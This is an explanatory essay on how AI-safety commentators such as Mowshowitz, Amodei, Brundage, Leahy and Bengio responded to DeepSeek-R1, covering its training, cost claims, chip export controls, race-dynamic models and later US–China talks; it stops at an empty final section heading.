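# How AI safety commentators responded to DeepSeek-R1: the US–China race, chip controls and open weights

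## What DeepSeek released and why it was called a Sputnik moment

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in written steps before answering. It scored about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time, and R1 was free for anyone to download. A week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost close to $600 billion in market value in a day. By then, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The Sputnik framing combines a claim that R1 was a similar shock with a demand for an all-out American response. People who work on the risks of advanced AI disagreed mainly about the response.

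Charles Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* (2025) traces DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, to 2023, when Liang Wenfeng started it as a side project of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which used AI to make trading decisions. Liang had been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021. US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, then limited what he could buy. DeepSeek trained its models on the H800, a slower version of Nvidia's H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 controls. Washington extended the controls to the H800 a year later. DeepSeek said its main constraint was compute, the computing power (in practice mostly AI chips) used to train and run models.

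### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose language model it published in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it cheaper to run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, took less than two months. On standard tests V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then frontier models, meaning they were at or near the highest capability available.

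To make a reasoning model, DeepSeek went back to V3 as it stood after pre-training and added reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics problem or a programming task, and writes 16 separate attempts at it.
2. A program marks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. An attempt also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. Nobody marks the reasoning itself.
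3. The program works out how each attempt did relative to the group: advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Limits on the size of each adjustment keep the process stable.

If four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing.

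DeepSeek first ran this procedure without the usual preliminary stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when the testers took the most common answer from many attempts. The written reasoning also grew longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" was almost absent early on but spiked after step 8,000. In one transcript the model stops partway through some algebra, announces an "aha moment" and starts the problem again. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it.

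Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, was less surprised. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, he pointed out that basic problem-solving strategies appear throughout the text any such model trains on, so reinforcement learning had plenty to build on. His view has some support in the paper by Guo and colleagues, which reports that V3's pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, though it says these answers were not included deliberately. R1-Zero is better evidence that reinforcement learning can draw out and sharpen abilities latent in a base model than that it can create them from nothing.

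R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained a model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then trained on about 800,000 more samples, roughly a quarter of them for tasks such as writing and translation. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

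The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces was 2029, against 2061. It scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and much lower on a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because its staff had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Mowshowitz, judging by use as well as benchmarks, put R1 "a notch below o1" and further behind the models OpenAI was about to release.

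The most widely repeated figure was $5.6 million, which refers to V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* counts 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. This excludes earlier research, trial runs and the training that turned V3 into R1, and because the rent is notional, it does not show what DeepSeek spent on buying chips. Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, complained that people kept equating the direct compute cost of V3 with the whole cost of creating R1. In January he had only an estimate of $2–3 million for the extra step. A revised version of the R1 paper puts it at $294,000 on the same assumption about rent, about a twentieth of the V3 run. Even with his higher estimate, Mowshowitz saw that anyone with a strong base model can turn it into a reasoning model cheaply. Whether the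 V3 figure should have surprised anyone became part of the argument over chip controls.

### The weights and the app

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, meaning that it published the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. Within days, one developer had a compressed copy of the full model running on two Apple desktop computers. R1 came under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use. DeepSeek had previously used its own licence, but non-standard terms proved a burden for developers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025). In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller, model on its outputs, and DeepSeek published six such models alongside R1.

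The notice also called R1 "fully open-source". Commenters in an Open Source Initiative forum thread, *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, objected that the company could claim at most "open weights", because it had not released the training data or parts of the training process.

Most people met R1 through DeepSeek's website and app, where the model runs on the company's servers. Unlike the downloadable model, the app stores users' data in China, according to DeepSeek's privacy policy. It also has a server-side filter, a safety check that the company runs around its hosted model and that is not part of the downloadable weights. According to Guo and colleagues, the filter compares each user's question with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to V3 with a set of safety standards and uses V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the answer. Users could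 see something like this happen when the app began an answer about Tiananmen Square and then deleted it. A locally run copy of R1 gave a reasonable account of 1989, although one tester got many refusals from the smaller distilled models too.

A model refuses when it declines to answer a request that is harmful or, as here, forbidden. Researchers who test safeguards often report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts, altered to get past the safeguards, that produce a harmful answer. For R1, this rate means little without knowing whether the testers used the app or the weights alone.

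### The last week of January

R1 came out on Monday 20 January, but the stock market did not react to the release itself. That week, the White House announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI infrastructure. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and word spread among programmers for several days. On Sunday 26 January, Andreessen posted his remark about Sputnik. The next morning, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that the free app had topped the App Store chart. It later led the free-app rankings in the United States and 51 other countries.

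On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek: What it means for tech stocks, AI startups, and everything in between*, called this the largest one-day loss in market value for any company in US history. Broadcom fell by more than 19%, and Oracle and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC by about 15% each. Investors had priced these companies assuming that better AI needs ever more chips, and R1 seemed to need few. Others immediately countered that people would find more uses for cheaper AI, so total demand for chips might rise. Nvidia recovered about 9% the next day. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, Mowshowitz's post on the sell-off, quotes another commentator's remark that its timing, days after the release, showed how inefficient the market was.

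President Trump spoke to House Republicans in Florida that same Monday. *Trump: DeepSeek 'wake-up call' for US tech giants* (The Hill, 2025) reports that he said R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries" and told them to concentrate on winning. He also thought it could be "very much a positive development", since American companies might now get the same results for less money. Companies moved faster than the government. *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call for U.S. tech* (Fortune, 2025) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward, and that Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Neither step shows that anyone dropped a safety test, but releasing early in response to a rival is how one would expect a race dynamic to start, with each developer becoming less cautious for fear of falling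 behind.

### How good the comparison was

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 184 pounds and did little more than transmit radio beeps, but it frightened Americans because it seemed to reveal a Soviet lead in technology. In 1958 President Eisenhower argued that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and national security, and the United States founded NASA shortly afterwards. A costly federal crash programme followed, and in 1969 American astronauts landed on the Moon. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, tells this as a success story in which the fright began decades of American dominance in science. Rampell wrote for Andreessen's firm, and the story shows why the phrase "Sputnik moment" appealed to people who wanted a large national effort.

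Others made the Sputnik comparison for narrower reasons. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) argued that America's advantage had been its stockpiles of chips and that DeepSeek had overcome it with better algorithms. Sinofsky and Casado (2025), in *DeepSeek: America's Sputnik Moment for AI?*, listed the model's open licence, its alleged $5.6 million training cost, its visible reasoning and its origin in a Chinese hedge fund.

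Analysts at two think tanks thought the comparison was poor. One was Huw Roberts, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, who took a Sputnik moment to mean that a rival had surpassed American capabilities and saw little sign of that. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), he noted that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could copy the rest from its publications, then apply them with more compute. Roberts thought a real Sputnik moment might come if China put cheap AI to work across its economy while American firms focused on scale, though the realisation would then be slow. It might also come if Chinese laboratories succeeded with a different approach, such as brain-inspired AI.

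In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* (2025), Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued that the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American expertise, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and on research that both countries share. He added that launching a first satellite is a single feat, while AI advances through many small improvements that competitors can adopt. Three other Chinese laboratories announced rival models at about the same time as DeepSeek, and Atalan thought Beijing had probably coordinated the timing. Mok thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise, and neither writer offers much evidence.

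Sputnik did something that no American satellite had done, whereas R1 roughly matched a product that OpenAI already sold. Critics of the Sputnik comparison therefore had the better case on the facts, but that did not settle how the United States should respond. Atalan, one of those critics, wrote that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet" and urged Washington to double down on AI infrastructure so that the next Chinese advance would not become one.

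The commentators concerned with AI risk held quite different posts. Mowshowitz was an independent writer. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some thirty governments. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he granted that the Chinese company had in some respects come close to the American frontier at lower cost. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI, and Lennart Heim studied compute and export controls at the RAND Corporation. They agreed on most of the facts about R1 but disagreed about what should follow from them.

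## The warning that race rhetoric crowds out caution

The warning is a causal argument with four steps:

1. A rival seems close, whether or not it really is.
2. Developers and governments become more afraid of losing.
3. They hurry.
4. They cut costly safety work first, because it does the least to help them win.

Mowshowitz made the full argument that race rhetoric crowds out caution within a week of R1's release. Bengio linked the harm directly to competition, saying that a "closer race" is usually bad for safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote mostly about how fast the race was moving and where it would lead.

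### Mowshowitz and the missile gap

In his post of 27 January 2025, Mowshowitz told people who thought China had taken the lead to calm down. He worried that a "jingoist" belief that America was behind would push the government into reckless measures, and wrote of "very strong Missile Gap vibes". The missile gap was the mistaken belief, common among Americans in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles.

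After R1, Mowshowitz expected American companies to want more chips and data centres, and he thought they would be right. He feared a full-on "race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work). In that frame of mind, he wrote, people would abandon every costly attempt to stop AGI from killing everyone, and AGI would also arrive sooner. Even without the extra hurry, he knew of no plan with much chance of working in time. He largely agreed with Brundage about R1, but while Brundage mainly worried that Washington might foolishly drop its export controls, Mowshowitz also feared an overreaction.

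Mowshowitz also conceded that racing might be reasonable if DeepSeek had a clear path to AGI and planned to publish the weights immediately, Beijing would let it, and the United States could neither prevent this nor make a deal. In that case, he asked, "What choice do we have?" He doubted most of these conditions. DeepSeek was short of chips, and he expected the Chinese Communist Party, which wants to stay in control, to object to an AGI that anyone could run. He suggested that Washington might call Beijing. His disagreement with people who wanted to race was therefore partly about facts, such as how close DeepSeek was to AGI and whether China would negotiate.

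### Adler, Leahy and a race already under way

Adler announced his departure from OpenAI on the day Nvidia's shares fell. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler called an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". No laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI working toward human goals, and he thought a faster race made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time. He described "a really bad equilibrium" in which even a laboratory that wants to be responsible has to speed up, because others can cut corners to catch up.

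Adler had left in mid-November 2024, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*, two months before DeepSeek released R1. Neither BGR nor Nolan quotes him on DeepSeek, though the timing of his statement made it look like a response to the model. The statement is good evidence that someone inside a leading laboratory saw a race dynamic before R1, but it provides little evidence about whether R1 made things worse.

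In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher* (The Spectator Australia, 29 January 2025), Leahy called R1 "but the latest event in the current race to AGI". He thought DeepSeek had succeeded through engineering tricks that others could easily copy, so any national lead would be "a fleeting illusion" unless governments restricted the research. He argued that whoever reached AGI first would soon lose control of it, because nobody knows how to control AI smarter than people. He wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with mutual monitoring, and compared it to the bans on chemical weapons and human cloning.

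Mowshowitz could imagine circumstances in which racing was the least bad option, whereas Leahy thought the winner would gain nothing. Leahy's conclusion depends on his premise about control. Someone who thinks a careful developer has a fair chance of keeping control of AGI can accept everything he wrote about copying and still want that developer to build it first.

Leahy and Adler both described a race that began before R1. RUSI noted that American spending was also already rising, citing the Stargate plan. The warning was that R1 would make an existing race worse, so neither fact refutes it, but they make it harder to blame R1 for the hurry that followed.

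### Why a smaller lead could mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made a formal version of the argument long before R1. It modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

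A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only if it sets its own safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is now the leader's safety. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

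*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

To stop the second team from trying, the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/*e*. (If Δ is larger than *e*, it can afford complete safety.)

If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the same team still wins, but its safety falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%.

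Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be applied to a missile gap, although they do not consider mistaken beliefs. A leader that is 0.4 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead would choose a safety of 0.125 when it could have chosen 0.5. Enmity also affects safety. With a lead of 0.1, halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.125 to 0.25. R1 could therefore have increased the danger by narrowing the American lead, and the Sputnik framing could have increased it by making a Chinese success seem less tolerable.

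Knowing the other side's capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, one third if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. DeepSeek published its methods and scores, which gave American companies a much better idea of how close it was.

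This argument depends on strong assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI settles the contest, that cutting precautions always speeds up development, and that each team chooses its best response to the others. They also assume a particular spread of capabilities, and the risk falls as capability matters more relative to cutting precautions. The first assumption fits January 2025 badly, because no one was about to win outright and companies expected to release many more models to customers who care about reliability. The model is a reason to think a closer race might reduce safety, but it doesn't measure how much R1 did so.

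*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the psychology behind this warning. Researchers put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also built up a risk to the player, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that a taste for risk does not fully explain unsafe choices, which can also result from fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits. However, the risk in this game fell on the player who took it. Developers racing to AGI would also be risking everyone else's lives, which could make them more careful or less.

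### Would caution hand over the lead?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the obvious reply that if one side slows down, a less careful rival may win. The paper describes this view as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. One of its objections is that people overestimate the gains from winning. Another is that racing makes the other side more likely to race. A simple prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because it treats the opponent's choice as fixed.

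Mowshowitz raised a different objection when writing about AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. He insisted that the companies are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers restraint as long as it trusts the others to hold back too. If he is right, reassurance could be enough to keep them careful, and talk of an unavoidable race would do damage by destroying that trust. In a true prisoner's dilemma, reassurance would achieve little without enforcement.

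*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With so many programmes, the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. That is a reason to doubt both that American restraint alone would achieve much and that beating China would make anyone safe. The paper also warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

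### OpenAI's hastened releases

The clearest effect of R1 was Altman's promise to bring releases forward, which he made on the day of Mowshowitz's post. The cause is plain from his message, which The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* quotes, because in it he also praised R1 and welcomed the competition.

The effect was probably small. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports that Altman went on to say OpenAI would mostly continue with its existing research roadmap. Mowshowitz was already expecting o3-mini, OpenAI's next reasoning model, within a week or two, so its release could not have been moved up by much. Altman's promise is evidence that OpenAI was hurrying, but not that it was doing less safety work.

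### The Paris summit

Two weeks later, representatives of more than 100 countries met in Paris for the third summit in a series that Britain had begun in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI there, and some 60 countries signed a 799-word final statement that had little to do with safety, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

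US Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) includes this qualification, but many accounts leave it out. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI, called the speech brilliant. Two weeks earlier, Leahy had named Sacks among those in the new administration who might be worried enough about AGI to support a ban.

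The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. Britain's refusal, at least, is weak evidence of indifference to danger, because its government complained that the statement did too little about national security. Mowshowitz (2025) was harder on the Americans, saying in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that they had themselves demanded that the text leave out the serious risks.

He also blamed R1. It seemed to him that "DeepSeek Ruined It For Everyone" because its marketing was so good that people panicked, decided someone had defected and gave up on cooperation. But he also gives other explanations in the post. France wanted money for its technology industry, and its government had close ties to Mistral, the leading French AI company. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* likewise describes the summit as a showcase for French start-ups, with talk of France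 "being back in the AI race". France had also chosen the word "Action" for the summit's name before R1 came out. R1 may have made the mood worse, but France and the Trump administration both had other reasons for playing down safety.

### The American AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published that July, opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, then refers to America's victory in the space race. The dates make it harder to see the plan as the Sputnik framing turned into policy. President Trump had ordered it on 23 January, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), and "global AI dominance" was already its purpose. That was three days after R1's release but four days before the market panic.

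The plan's contents also fit the warning poorly. Mowshowitz (2025), in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, wrote that the plan opens in "Full Racing Mindset" but that its proposals are far better than its rhetoric. They include research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems, and better methods of testing models. The plan also has sections on biosecurity and on evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. According to Lawfare, people concerned with AI safety generally applauded these parts. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many provisions lacked effective enforcement.

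The warning is better supported on regulation. On 31 January 2025, Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that some people would use DeepSeek as a reason to eliminate domestic oversight. By then, the policy analyst Dean Ball had argued in notes on R1 that fierce competition was coming and that America must quickly reverse a "torrent" of state AI laws. He had opposed such laws before R1 and used it as a further argument against them. Ball later joined the White House and worked on the plan, under which agencies are to consider a state's regulatory climate when they award AI funding. Still, the administration kept the research, which doesn't slow companies down, and targeted rules that might. This fits the prediction that burdensome precautions are dropped first, though R1 was at most a minor reason for the administration's choice.

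### The talks of September 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI safety twenty months after R1, which suggests that race rhetoric had not made cooperation impossible. Before the talks, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

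President Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

None of these accounts connects the talks to R1, and the rivalry had not faded. Lim and Kok describe fierce competition and accusations of AI theft, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. Still, Mowshowitz's hope that someone would pick up the phone had partly come true. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between rivals because it reduces enmity, and an incident channel might build a little trust. The terms Xinhua reported would not require either country to slow down.

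## The argument that R1 strengthened the case for chip controls

DeepSeek had nearly matched o1 with chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American rules. Some people concluded that the export controls had failed, or that chips mattered less than previously thought. Amodei published a reply on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier and now called them "even more existentially important". Heim and Brundage also wanted to keep the controls, but Brundage expected less from them.

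### Falling costs and larger budgets

Amodei began with scaling, the tendency of models to improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better algorithms and hardware make each level of performance less expensive to reach. If a new technique doubles efficiency, a company can reach 40% for $5 million, or about 46% for the original $10 million. Amodei thought companies would choose the better model and also raise their budgets, because more intelligent systems are so valuable, and that cheaper training would therefore not reduce the demand for chips.

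He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so he expected an equally good model to cost between a quarter and a third as much by January 2025. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two, which should halve the cost again. Taking the quarter and halving it, V3 could cost an eighth as much as the American models and still be "on trend".

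He wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost about 5.4 times as much as V3's $5.6 million run, less than the eightfold difference he would have expected.

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess. Heim and Konstantin Pilz wrote in *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* (Just Security, 2025) that better algorithms alone typically halve training costs every eight months, which is 2^(12/8), or about 2.8-fold a year, before hardware improvements. Amodei's figure seems to include hardware, so the two estimates may be closer than they look. He also cited a 2020 paper by his own team that put algorithmic progress at 1.68-fold a year. The last column below multiplies one year's fall in cost by his factor of two for quality.

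| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | What it counts | Expected discount for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020 | 1.68-fold | Algorithms | 3.4-fold |
| Just Security, 2025 | 2.8-fold | Algorithms | 5.7-fold |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4-fold | Algorithms and, apparently, hardware | 8-fold |

A 5.4-fold discount would put V3 ahead of the 2020 trend, close to the second trend and behind the third. Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders can't check which is right. But at any of these rates, he was right to reject the popular story that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

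Pilz and Heim estimated that a final training run for a GPT-4-level model would cost about $3 million. V3 cost nearly twice that, though it was better than the original GPT-4. They were less sure about R1, whose low price could mean that DeepSeek led in efficient reasoning. Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could briefly produce good reasoning models. He expected this to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this kind of training.

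### Why efficiency might make chips more valuable

Just Security's article gives two reasons why DeepSeek's advances made compute more important. First, a company with a vast cluster can use the same techniques to build a far more capable system. Second, reasoning models do better the longer they work on a problem, so compute limits both how many "AI workers" a country can run and how skilled each one is. With more chips, DeepSeek could have trained a stronger model and served more users.

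These are good reasons to think chips still mattered, but weaker reasons to think they mattered more than before. On Amodei's illustrative curve, doubling efficiency adds about six percentage points whatever a company's budget, so a company with ten times the money stays 20 points ahead. Mowshowitz, who supported the controls, also doubted that cheaper training made compute matter "even more". Compute matters more only if a given lead is worth more as AI approaches human ability. Amodei believed this, because AI that can help build its successor might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

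The economist Samuel Hammond argued that it was no surprise China had "caught up", because the controls were barely one chip generation old. He expected them to start to constrain China, and to widen its gap with the US, in 2025 and 2026. He also thought DeepSeek had trained on banned H100s, and that this showed the need for better enforcement. Mowshowitz doubted that DeepSeek had used banned H100s and accepted the company's account of its training run.

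### Fifty thousand chips or millions

The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei put their cost at around $1 billion and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many. DeepSeek had used only 2,048 chips to train V3, which would have left the rest for research and running models. Amodei therefore saw DeepSeek as a well-supplied company with talented engineers, not as proof that AI companies could do without chips.

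He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips, he wrote, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with both the United States and China having such AI. China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. In his view, only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

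Some of his evidence for the controls is ambiguous. He took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since without them it would have owned only H100s. But he also thought that some of its chips had very likely been smuggled. His claim about millions of chips is easier to test.

### Brundage and the end of monopoly

Brundage, in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, started from much the same facts. At OpenAI he had seen that rivals usually matched each advance within months, or a few years at most, and for less money because they could build on published work. Developers needed scale (compute and data) and skill (dozens to hundreds of talented people), but there was no "secret ingredient" for the United States to protect. He concluded that the country would not have a monopoly on superhuman AI.

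He still wanted to enforce the controls and keep them up to date. He asked Congress and the White House to give more money and technical help to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them. More chips would still bring better models and more users, and he allowed that automated AI research might put the United States far ahead. But second place would give China great military and economic power, and only a ruinous war could stop it entirely. The controls might also help Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI by forcing them to concentrate on efficiency.

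Brundage therefore wanted the United States to compete with China while cooperating on three problems:

- They should measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons.
- They should share what they learn about alignment, so that advanced systems do not escape human control.
- They should negotiate rules for military AI and eventually enforce them in a way that each side can verify.

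He accepted the Sputnik comparison in a narrow sense. Sputnik showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort, not that the Soviet Union was superior overall. Other countries followed, and they competed but also had to avoid hitting one another's satellites.

Brundage's disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how valuable a lead is. Amodei hoped a temporary lead might become permanent, whereas Brundage planned for a world in which China also has very powerful AI. Someone who shares Brundage's expectation can support the same chip rules but has much more reason to start negotiating early.

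### Using a lead to buy time

Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Amodei for the newsletter ChinaTalk soon after the essay, asked him how he could support the controls after warning about races for years. Amodei answered that if the two countries were evenly matched, neither would have a reason to stop. With a two-year lead, the United States might be able to spend six months making its systems safe. A country can get ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, and only the second leaves it more time to be careful. He admitted that the plan might be "futile".

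This resembles the reasoning in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a larger lead lets the leading team take more precautions. But a stolen AI model could wipe out the lead. Schneider doubted that a government that could not protect its own officials' emails would protect an AI company's secrets. Amodei thought that keeping the weights from a foreign state for two years would be hard but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. He added that a stolen model is fairly easy to run but much harder to use for developing the next one. China would also need enough chips to run it at scale, so the controls would retain some value after a theft, though they don't replace good security.

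Trying to get far ahead could also make the race worse. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wanted, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. Armstrong and colleagues' formula partly answers the first question. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.125. If controls double the lead but also raise enmity to its maximum of 1, safety still rises to 0.2. In this model, controls reduce safety only if they raise enmity proportionally more than the lead. The formula doesn't account for a rival building its own chip industry or attacking in response, or for whether the United States could control the AI.

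Amodei also had a commercial interest, since he ran a competitor of DeepSeek. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* presented his argument as a preference for all-powerful American-owned AI over the Chinese-owned kind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar concern about his later proposals, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to be cautious about figures that only Anthropic can check, such as the cost of Sonnet. It weakens the case for controls less, because people without his stake in Anthropic reached similar conclusions. Ball, a sceptic of the controls, also denied that R1 showed they were failing.

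### Chip rules after R1

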